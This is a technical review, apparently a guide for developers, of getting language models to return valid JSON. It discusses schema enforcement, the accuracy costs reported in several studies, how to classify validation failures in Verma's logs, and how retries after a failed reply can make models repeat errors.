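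Google Cloud's documentation still gives a milder form of this advice. It tells developers to put the schema only in the setting meant for it, since repeating it in the prompt can reduce performance. It permits examples where necessary, provided that their fields are in exactly the schema's order. The documentation says that replies follow this order, but also that they don't strictly do so unless the developer sets a field called `propertyOrdering`. Setting it explicitly removes the uncertainty.

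Other providers encourage examples. OpenAI suggests adding them to the system message when replies contain mistakes, even with an enforced schema. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes how developers can attach sample inputs to a tool, which the server puts in the prompt next to the schema. The server rejects any sample that breaks the schema, which prevents some conflicts between the two.

The results of Tenckhoff and colleagues seem to contradict Google's advice against repeating the schema, but different setups may explain this. Google counts the schema towards the length of the prompt and uses its field names and descriptions to guide the model, so a second copy adds little and could conflict with the first. Tenckhoff and colleagues used Ollama, a program for running open models, and the prompt may have been their models' main source for the schema. None of the three companies supports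 its advice with measurements, so a developer who uses Gemini has reason to test the prompt with and without the example.

*Using Semantic Examples to Mitigate Syntactic Conflicts in Constrained LLM Output* (Phoenix, 2025) instead proposes keeping the examples but writing them in another notation. To get JSON, the developer could write the examples in YAML. The model would learn what to put in each field without learning details of JSON syntax that the engine might block.

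Because models copy the format of examples, the examples should use the same format as the schema. If the schema requires JSON, examples in YAML make YAML more likely, so the mask would have to override the model from the first brace onwards. With JSON examples, it would only have to do so where the examples and the schema differ. If enforcement failed, the YAML examples would probably also lead to a YAML reply. Examples that match the schema exactly avoid both problems. The program can easily generate them with the same code that defines the schema, in the same field order, and run them through its validator.

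The shop's example already meets this standard, since its reply has "day" followed by "units". With Gemini, the developer could remove the shorthand schema from the system message and keep the example. With a model on the shop's own server, keeping both makes more sense.

### Enforcement in practice

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, uses Gemini 2.5 to divide television news programmes into stories. GDELT's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that when the team relied on a prompt instruction to return only JSON, Gemini often put text before, after and between the objects and made small errors in the JSON itself. With some versions of the prompt, as many as half the objects were invalid. The team wrote more and more code to repair them and still had trouble. After the team switched to an enforced schema, the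 output was "nearly flawless".

This account covers one project and gives no before-and-after counts, but the change it describes is large, and the failures were the kind that a mask prevents. The project's schema attaches the list of required fields to the array of stories instead of to the story objects inside it, which is probably a mistake. In JSON Schema, "required" has no effect on an array, and Google Cloud treats fields as optional by default, so the schema may have allowed Gemini to leave out a title or description, though Gemini apparently seldom did.

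Other users have had less success. In *Structured output ignoring schema field names*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini replaces field names with synonyms. The schema had "score_awarded", but the replies had "mark", "mark_awarded", "score" or "grade". Telling the model to match the schema made little difference, and the user wrote more than 200 lines of code to change the names back.

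A mask that allowed only "score_awarded" would have made these replies impossible. The user doesn't show the schema, so the cause is uncertain. If the field was optional and the schema allowed extra fields, a reply with "grade" would have been valid. The schema may also never have reached the engine. This seems to have happened in *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, where another user found that Gemini ignored a schema sent through an OpenAI-compatible interface. The same request through Google's own interface returned the correct result.

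A developer can check whether enforcement is active by making the prompt contradict the schema. The shop could ask for the forecast as a plain list in the prompt while requiring the JSON object in the server's settings. If the reply is `- Friday: 47`, nothing is enforcing the schema, and any valid JSON the application has received came from the prompt alone.

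## When a valid reply has the wrong contents

Once a server enforces the schema, nearly every reply parses. But a wrong forecast in valid JSON still counts as a success, so the parse rate can rise while the answers get worse.

### A disputed result from 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared prose replies with replies in JSON, XML and YAML in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes NRDN. When Llama 3 8B answered in JSON, only 0.148% of its replies had parsing errors, but its accuracy was 38 percentage points lower than in prose.

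Parsing errors therefore explain almost none of the gap. Field order can explain a loss like this. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field on this task, so it produced an answer before working through the problem. On classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON mode often matched or beat prose.

Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal published by the makers of the constrained decoding engine Outlines, objects that the prose and JSON prompts were different. One recorded prompt for JSON mode told the model to "use the tool" without naming the tool or mentioning JSON or the fields. Kurt also criticises the use of a second model to extract the answers. On one set of recorded prose replies, measured accuracy was 35% when a strict text pattern extracted the answers, 57% with the second model and 61% with a looser pattern.

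Kurt then reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's company has a commercial interest in this result, and the gains are small. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so four points is six questions. On that task, both columns come from the same prompt, which requested JSON and included a worked example. The rerun suggests that enforcing the format does no harm when the prompt describes it properly, but it doesn't isolate any harm from requesting JSON. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) accepts the rebuttal for Llama 3 8B, despite its title.

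### Higher validity without higher accuracy

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles to six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. They required replies in JSON, XML, markdown or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting maths. A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format.

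| Condition | Valid format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reply | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for the format. Enforcing the format made far more replies valid and lowered accuracy only slightly further. Adding examples and a schema description to the prompt didn't close the gap, so examples can fix a reply's format without making the reply as accurate as a free-form answer.

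Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, even with reasoning off. Enforcing a format other than JSON could still cause large losses. When XML was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

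*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reported larger losses. It mostly tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three of them each attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

The share of replies that were both valid and correct barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers had been in replies that a program couldn't use. However, the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. That is worse for most applications, because a program can detect a parse failure and try again, but it will store a wrong answer if the JSON is valid.

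Ray also had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the replies satisfied the schema whether or not the server enforced it, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute request.

A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the short problems also fell, from 39.0% to 23.7%. But SmolLM2, one of the smaller models, improved because it did so poorly with the prompt alone.

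### Counting replies that are both valid and correct

Galeone and colleagues combine both requirements in one measure, output accuracy, which is the share of replies that are valid JSON with the required fields and also have the right answer. They measured it for GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt didn't mention a format, the models solved 77% to 85% of the arithmetic problems, but their output accuracy was zero because none of the replies was in JSON.

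Enforcement did not always improve this measure. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 74% with a short prompt that requested JSON, but 33% when the server enforced JSON and the prompt didn't mention it. Under the same enforcement, more than half of Gemma 2 9B's replies were exact duplicates. These prompts have the flaw Kurt found in the 2024 study, so the results are better evidence against leaving the format out of the prompt than against enforcement.

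In the results of Lee and colleagues, 57.3% of replies without enforcement were correct and 55.7% were valid, so between 13% and 55.7% must have been both. With enforcement, between 47.9% and 55.7% must have been both. Enforcement could therefore have made many more replies usable even though slightly fewer were correct.

The measure can also show when parsing changes a value. On harder maths problems, Galeone and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to write its answers in LaTeX, which uses many backslashes. Only 47% of the replies were valid JSON, and 8.5% were both valid and correct. When they revised the prompt to request plain notation such as "3/4", these shares rose to 78% and 39%.

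Galeone and colleagues blame backslash sequences that JSON doesn't allow. But JSON does allow others, such as `\t` for a tab and `\f` for a page break. If a model writes `\frac{1}{2}` with a single backslash, the parser accepts it and returns a page break followed by `rac{1}{2}`.

### Limited capacity as an explanation

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm when the model has no spare capacity, because keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order competes with solving the problem. If so, a schema should reduce performance only a little on easy problems and a lot on problems near the model's limit.

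To test this, Fan gave several models 100 hard competition problems under different prompts. One prompt let the model reason freely. Another requested a long JSON object with fields for the approach, each step and the answer. A third requested the same information in prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of a longer prompt.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
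|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On easy arithmetic, requesting JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. The size of the schema also mattered. When it had only one reasoning field and an answer, Haiku and GPT-4o mini did about as well on the hard problems as with free reasoning.

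The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. About half of Haiku's JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 its accuracy rose to 84%. Fan reports no parse failures, but the script took the last number in the reply when it couldn't parse the JSON. A strict parser would have rejected the truncated replies, so much of Haiku's lost accuracy would have shown up as parse errors in a real application.

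Sonnet's result is also uncertain. It originally scored 93% in a separate test of the long schema, but scored only 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. If the later scores are right, the problem affects even the strongest model in the table.

Spare capacity is also hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without JSON, so accuracy can't explain why only Haiku did worse with it. Fan points to efficiency, because on problems that both solved, Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665. But a model that writes more also reaches the length limit sooner, which could also explain Haiku's result. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for the theory, because none of its replies were truncated and a higher limit barely helped.

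Lee and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory. Requesting a format was enough to lower accuracy, as Fan would predict. But the effect differed between Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, which had similar average scores without a format (67% and 71%). When the prompt requested one, Qwen lost about 6 points and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5. Training in structured output may matter as much as capacity.

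Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and that correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Some models may have reasoned less, but that can't be the whole explanation either, since Fan's long schema made GPT-4o mini's replies longer.

Ray's answer-only schema is a different case because it leaves no room for reasoning, which is why Fan excludes such schemas from the theory. GPT-4o scored 17% with an answer-only object and 59% when the object also had a reasoning field.

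The calendar result is the hardest to reconcile with the other two studies. Both versions requested the same object without any reasoning and differed only in enforcement. In Lee and colleagues' study, enforcement had little further effect on accuracy, and Fan didn't test constrained decoding. Only the durations were wrong, whereas a general shortage of capacity would presumably have affected dates and names too. It looks more like a problem with how that model and engine handled one field.

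Fan's theory is still useful because it points to hard problems, long schemas and small models as places to look for losses. The evidence that large models are affected is weak. Claude Opus 4.7's score on 133 competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON, a net loss of seven problems, which could be due to chance. With reasoning switched on, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

### Letting the model reason first

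The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer:

```
{"reason": "Sales have been higher since Wednesday.",
 "day": "Friday", "units": 47}
```

The reason can influence the number only if it comes first, so a developer who enforces a schema has to make sure the engine keeps that order.

Ray compared several designs in a smaller study, with four small models and 20 problems of each type. The table shows the share of replies that passed a check of both format and answer:

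| Design | Passed |
|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt only | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema, reasoning and answer | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning first, structured answer afterwards | 40.7% |

A reasoning field isn't always enough. The formats that Lee and colleagues tested already had one before the answer, and the open models still lost accuracy. In a two-step reply, the first call doesn't mention the format at all. For the shop, it could end like this:

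```
Forecast the sales for Friday. Explain your reasoning,
then state the forecast.
```

The second call only converts the result:

```
Put the final forecast from this analysis into one JSON
object: {"day": string, "units": integer}

<analysis>
(the first reply goes here)
</analysis>
```

The second prompt is mostly prose, and the model might copy that format, so it makes sense to enforce the schema in this call. The program should also check that the number in the object appears in the analysis, because the conversion can introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B.

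Lee and colleagues compared the two-step reply with a single structured reply across 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-step reply significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points, but it requires two calls and about twice as many tokens. Switching on the model's built-in reasoning produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 combinations.

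Fan tried a cheaper version in which the model reasons in prose and then writes the JSON in the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% for free reasoning. A program that uses this design has to remove the prose before parsing the JSON.

Forcing a tool call can instead lead a model to skip its reasoning. GPT-4o mini usually did this when it had to submit its answer through a tool, and it solved 10% of the hard problems, compared with 60% when it could reason freely. When the tool was optional, it mostly answered in text and solved 57%.

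The shop's forecast is a simple task with a small schema, so a single reply may be good enough. A developer can test the two-step version on past weeks before paying for a second call every day.

### Wrong values in extracted data

Many applications need a model to copy facts out of a document. This should require less reasoning than a maths problem, but errors are still common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions about a source by filling in a JSON schema. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings, all converted to text beforehand. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

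The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each type of source. A value had to match the reference answer exactly.

| Source | Best model | Replies that satisfied the schema | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

On the text questions, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema almost every time, but fewer than half of its objects were correct in every field. In one meeting, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". In a test of three models on the meetings, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

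Exact matching exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American" and marks correct items wrong if they are in a different order. The models are also older than the strongest ones now available.

Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still had an error in the reference answer after review. The three best models on text scored within half a point of each other, so their order means little.

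Other benchmarks have the same problem. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, report major errors in the reference answers of every existing structured-output dataset they examined. They therefore built four datasets with carefully checked answers. Their company develops tools for finding errors in model output, so it benefits from such findings.

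One of these datasets has fields for 56 kinds of personal information, such as ages and credit card numbers. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents completely right. If errors in different fields were independent, about 30% of the documents would be completely right, so the errors apparently cluster in certain documents.

The same arithmetic applies to the reference answers. If 1% of the reference values were wrong, independently of each other, about 43% of the documents would have at least one wrong reference value, and a perfect model would seem to fail on those documents. Anyone who builds a test set from past records should therefore check the answers by hand, especially where a good model disagrees with them.

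### Less varied answers

Some requests have no single correct answer, but asking for JSON can still change which answers models give. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* used 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", each asking for a one-word answer in plain text or in a JSON object. For "Pick a word", "serendipity" made up 41% of answers in plain text and 64% in JSON, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36.

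As in the study by Lee and colleagues, asking for JSON caused most of the loss of variety, and enforcing the schema added little. XML reduced variety about as much as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the full set of prompts. The effect differed widely between models, and only six of the 44 changed significantly when analysed individually. Some answers changed completely. Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a colour in plain text but always did in JSON.

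This doesn't matter for extraction, where only one value is right, but it could matter if the shop wanted ideas for new products. The developer could request the ideas in prose and convert them to JSON in a second call, though the study didn't test whether this preserves the variety.

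## Checking replies and finding out why they failed

A pass/fail check is enough for a program to accept or reject a reply. But a developer who wants fewer failures also needs to know why replies fail, because a truncated reply, a code fence and an overlong field each need a different fix.

### The order of the checks

Suppose the shop now wants its forecast split by product. The schema has the fields "day", "bread", "milk" and "units". The day must be one of the seven full names, and the units must equal bread plus milk. The model returns this:

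````
```json
{"day": "Fri", "bread": 29, "milk": 18, "units": 46}
```
````

The reply has three faults, and a program that stops at the first error finds only the fence.

| Check | Result | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Completion status | The reply finished normally | Status, number of tokens, length limit |
| Raw parse | Error at the first character | Error message and complete raw reply |
| Fence removal | The contents parse | That there was a fence |
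| Schema validation | "Fri" is not a permitted day | Field, rule and value for every error |
| Rules across fields | 29 + 18 is 47, not 46 | The rule and the values |

The completion status is the first thing to check because it can explain failures that the text alone may not. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the values to look for, such as "refusal" and "max_tokens" (the length limit), and OpenAI also has one for replies that its content filter interrupted. A request can also fail before the model writes anything. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, 19% of the failures occurred because the files exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 PDF pages, which better format instructions can't fix.

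A reply that reached the length limit may still be complete. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports on models that returned JSON arrays under a limit of 900 tokens. Of 11,691 replies, 2,249 stopped at the limit, but only 2,242 lacked a complete array, so at least seven had finished the array before the cutoff. It therefore makes sense to log the status and the parse result separately. With larger limits, the number of incomplete arrays fell to 101.

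The program should next try to parse the reply exactly as it arrived, and save the whole text if parsing fails. The saved text can help show why it failed. In some failures in *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI control of electron microscopes, the model had used up its tokens on reasoning and the JSON broke off before the closing brace. In others, the JSON was fine and the benchmark's parser was at fault, although the failures looked like truncation.

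If the raw reply fails to parse, the program can remove any code fence and parse the contents. Some programs also search the reply for anything that looks like a JSON object. The log should then record which method succeeded, since a search may pick the wrong object.

Schema validation checks whatever the parser returned. Pydantic gives each error a short code, which is easier to count than a message. Pydantic's *Validation Errors* lists `int_parsing` for text that it can't convert to a whole number and `extra_forbidden` for a field that the schema doesn't allow. If a model puts a number in quotation marks, the log won't show it unless the developer turns on strict mode, described in Pydantic's *Strict Mode*.

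Checking the sum requires separate code because JSON Schema has no keyword for adding fields. In Pydantic, such checks often run only after every field has passed. A loop that sends the model one round of errors at a time might therefore need three retries for this reply, one each for the fence, the day and the sum. To diagnose failures, the developer can run the sum check separately whenever the three numbers are present.

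The log also needs the exact prompt and the model version. If the past sales in the prompt used "Mon" and "Tue", the model may have written "Fri" to match them, but checking this requires the prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, provides common field names for such logs, including names for the requested output type and the reason a reply ended.

### How Verma sorted the failures

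Verma's study of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models shows what researchers can learn from this kind of log. In each run, a model answered one question, about general knowledge or company finances, in three steps. It first picked out the people, places or things in the question and gave each an identifier. It then listed facts about them, and finally wrote an answer with a confidence score.

Each step had its own schema. The system message contained the full schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without code fences. Pydantic checked each reply. If a reply failed, the program sent the error message to the model and asked again, up to three more times. An attempt is one reply at one step, so a run with no failures takes three attempts, one per step.

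A script gave each failed attempt one category, using the first of these rules that applied:

1. The reply starts with a code fence.
2. It starts with at least 20 characters of prose and has a JSON object further on.
3. It is a JSON object with at least two of JSON Schema's own keywords, such as "properties" and "required", as top-level fields. Verma calls this schema mirroring, because the model returns the schema instead of data that fits it.
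4. Otherwise, Pydantic's error type determines the category. If there are several errors, the most frequent type counts.

The order of the checks matters because Pydantic reports only the consequences of the first three faults. An earlier version of the script checked Pydantic's errors first. It labelled mirrored schemas as missing fields and prose before the JSON as parse errors, so a developer would have looked for the wrong problem.

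| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Pattern, such as the form of an identifier | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema mirroring | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other parse error | 1 | 0.1% |

The only parse error was an empty reply from Claude Sonnet 5 that had used exactly 4,096 tokens, the length limit. The model may have reached the limit before writing any visible text, but Verma's program didn't log the stop reason, so the cause is uncertain.

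Verma, the study's only author, also labelled samples by hand. These labels matched the script's in 97% of cases when Verma could see the script's label, but in only 69 of 100 when it was hidden. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma couldn't confirm by eye that a text was too long. Software can measure length reliably, so the low agreement doesn't cast much doubt on the counts. However, no second person has tested the definitions.

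Another schema would produce a different mix of failures. Verma found no type errors, though Pydantic's default mode may have hidden some. Singh and colleagues count wrong types and missing fields as separate kinds of failure. One model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, returned invalid JSON for 13.2% of the text records, while most of the others stayed below 2%.

### Similar failure rates with different causes

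Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the study's 1,126 failures. Without it, the overall failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. This table gives the results for each model with the main schema:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema mirroring | 73% |
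| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length limit | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Pattern | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Pattern | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Length limit | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Pattern | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Pattern | 89% |

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed about equally often, but each needs a different remedy. The shares for the four most reliable models rest on only 9 to 14 failures each. Newer versions can behave differently from older ones. Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, but Sonnet 5 often did. Anthropic has since released Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which the study doesn't cover.

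The causes of failure also depend on the task. Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of the time on both general knowledge and finance questions, but fences caused 81% of its failures on general knowledge and only 25% on finance, where length limits were the most common cause at 42%. A developer therefore has to log failures in the actual application rather than rely on a table like this one to identify a model's typical failure.

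### Testing a schema change on saved replies

Saved replies let a developer test a looser schema without calling the model again. Verma did this with 178 attempts by Sonnet 4.6. Of these, 28 had failed, 18 of them because text was too long. When Verma raised the length limits for three text fields and checked the same replies again, all 18 passed, so the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

Most of the texts were only slightly too long. For example, eight notes had 251 to 315 characters, when the limit was 250. If the limit comes from a real constraint, such as the width of a database column, the developer can't simply raise it. But if it was arbitrary, measuring some typical replies before setting it would have avoided most of these failures.

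A single error category can also combine different faults. Verma's identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter, so one GPT-5.6 model failed with "888_7th_avenue", a street address. The same pattern limited identifiers to 31 characters, so Pydantic also reported overlong ones as pattern errors. When Verma allowed identifiers to start with a digit and ran two GPT-5.6 models again, failures caused by the first character fell from four to zero, but overlong identifiers rose from four to ten. These numbers are too small to show whether the change made long identifiers more common. Still, a separate length rule would have made it obvious that there were two problems.

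### What a code fence can hide

When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies, only 48.0% passed. Almost all the others had a field that was too long. The pass rate was 90% for Sonnet 5 and 45% for Haiku. Including the length violations that the fences had hidden raised the study's total from 263 to 590.

This affects how to read Verma's comparison of three system messages, which used Haiku and the general-knowledge questions. The baseline already forbade code fences. A stricter version repeated the ban in stronger language and warned that the program would reject any reply that started with backticks. The few-shot version showed a short JSON object as a correct reply and the same object in a code fence as an incorrect one.

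| Share of attempts | Baseline | Stricter | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Had a code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length violation as the main category | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Any length violation, including under a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The last row shows that overlong texts were about as common with the few-shot prompt as before. The main categories show more of them only because the prompt reduced the number of fences, so fewer overlong texts were hidden by them.

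Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is better. The baseline had 1,066 attempts, while the other prompts had fewer than 200 each, started later and were tested on a different selection of questions. The percentages also include retries. Every first reply under the baseline had a fence, but only 49.0% of all attempts did, because the fences disappeared in later attempts.

The few-shot prompt is also not a good test of examples in the requested schema, because its example object had made-up fields ("example_field" and "count") and no corresponding input. It could show the model that JSON should come without a fence, but not what the fields should contain.

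### What the retries repaired

Haiku's runs reached 475 steps, and its first reply failed at every one. After the first error message, 240 of the second replies passed, while 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no reply had a fence, and every failure was a length violation. Haiku eventually produced a valid reply at 451 of the 475 steps.

At the remaining 24 steps, Haiku used up all four attempts. In each case, the field that was too long in the last reply had also been too long in the first. But as long as the reply had a code fence, the error message reported only invalid JSON, so at 23 of these steps Haiku received the message about length just once, before its final attempt.

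Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages mentioned only a parse error although the contents of the fence also broke the schema. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the message but did not test whether this helps. The study also included no retries without an error message, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the message rather than from having another try.

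Of 973 runs, 948 eventually completed all three steps, including every run by seven of the nine models. Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs (86%) but needed about 9.4 attempts for each completed run. A developer who counted only finished runs might not notice that the program was making three times as many calls as necessary.

### Which failures format copying could explain

Verma's prompts happen to resemble the shop's first prompt. In the second and third steps, they listed the previous step's results on lines starting with hyphens and required a reply in JSON. The runs include 1,923 first replies to such prompts.

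None of the models replied with just a list. Among all the failures, including those in side experiments, only nine non-empty replies started with something other than a brace, bracket or fence, and all nine had a JSON object further on. The fenced replies in the main results weren't lists either, because none caused a parse error once the fence was removed.

This suggests that these models rarely reply with a plain list when the prompt presents past data that way but clearly demands JSON. Verma didn't also present the same data as JSON, so this isn't a controlled test. The system message contained a complete schema written in JSON, which may have influenced the replies more than the hyphenated list did. The shop's short description of the format might have less influence than a schema.

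Schema mirroring is a better candidate for copying, since the text that the model returns is in the prompt. With the shop's schema, such a reply might look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"day": "Friday", "units": 47},
 "required": ["day", "units"]}
```

But copying can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o mirrored the schema in 29 of its 70 first replies at the last step but in none at the first two, although every step's prompt included a schema. Verma didn't investigate the cause and observed no mirroring in the GPT-5.6 models. A developer who sees this failure could replace the full schema with a shorthand such as `{"day": string, "units": integer}` and check whether the mirroring stops.

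The code fences in first replies are unlikely to be copies, because the baseline prompt contained none. *Less Is More* attributes the fences in its mobile app to training data, where they often surround code. In that app, telling the model not to use fences reduced them to about 20–30% of replies. A fence in a retry could be a copy, because the prompt then includes the failed reply.

Copying can also produce an empty reply. Anthropic warns that if a program adds user text after every tool result, Claude may follow that pattern and end its turn without writing anything, as if the user were due to speak next. Anthropic gives this explanation without published measurements, but it is easy to test by removing the extra text.

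Format copying doesn't explain the overlong fields, because a note has the same layout at 240 characters or 260. It also doesn't explain "888_7th_avenue", which follows the wording of a name rather than a layout. Rearranging the past data probably wouldn't fix either problem. Enforcing the schema should prevent the fences and mirrored schemas, though Verma didn't test this. Anthropic's schema enforcement, for example, probably wouldn't prevent the overlong fields.

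## Retrying after a failed reply

A program that rejects a reply usually calls the model again. It typically leaves the failed reply in the prompt as an assistant message and adds the error as a user message. If the shop's first reply was `- Friday: 47`, the second prompt includes that line as one of the model's own replies. Camassa and Shiller planted replies in this position and found that a single one can override an instruction, so the error message has to outweigh an extra example of the wrong format.

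### How a recorded failure affects the next attempt

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether recording a failed tool call makes a model less likely to write it again. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial services. Each model received requests in a simulated office with twelve tools, along with a call with a deliberate mistake, such as `find_contacts` for a tool named `find_contact`, and the resulting error message.

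The main measure is the corrective gain:

G = ln P(failed call | prompt before the attempt) − ln P(failed call | prompt with the call and its error)

A positive gain means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call. If the probability of that call instead rises from 1% to 5%, the gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.05, or about −1.6.

The gain was negative on average for all six models, and in at least 90% of individual cases for each model. On average, the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong. The failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none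 before the attempt. The rate was 27% to 43% for three models and 3% or less for the other three.

The models might repeat a call because they copy its text from the context, or because they misinterpret the error. To distinguish between these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral note, "Call recorded."

copying term = ln P(failed call | call and neutral note) − ln P(failed call | before)

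meaning term = ln P(failed call | call and error) − ln P(failed call | call and neutral note)

The copying term and the meaning term add up to −G. In the office tests, −G averaged 17.4, and copying made up 14.5 of that, or 83%. The meaning term was small but positive, so the error messages made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because they named the tool and argument again. In a second test, with short Python programs, the error messages slightly discouraged repeats, but copying was still far stronger. For one model, the copying term was 71 and the meaning term was −0.7.

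Induction heads could produce this kind of copying, though Gumaan didn't examine the models' internals. In two of the models, neither a terse error message nor a detailed one with a hint measurably changed the probability of repeating the failed call, but quoting the call in the message raised it slightly. Recording the same failure twice made another repeat about 28 times as likely as recording it once.

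Gumaan measured repeats of whole calls, not of layouts. Models this small would plausibly also follow a failed list with another list, but this is an inference.

### Remedies and their limits

Replacing the failed call with a short description naming the tool and the type of mistake removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed did at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the wording of the description. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability almost unchanged.

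Gumaan then had one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. "Repeats" is the share of failed calls that exactly matched an earlier failed call.

| After a failure | Repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error | 31% | 29% | 10 |
| Keep them and add "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 14 |
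| Describe the failure | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| Delete the attempt | 80% | 67% | 8 |
| Keep them and block exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| Describe the failure and block exact repeats | 7% | 4% | 8 |

Deleting the failed call raised repeats 2.6-fold because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same prompt. Gumaan concludes that the prompt has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call.

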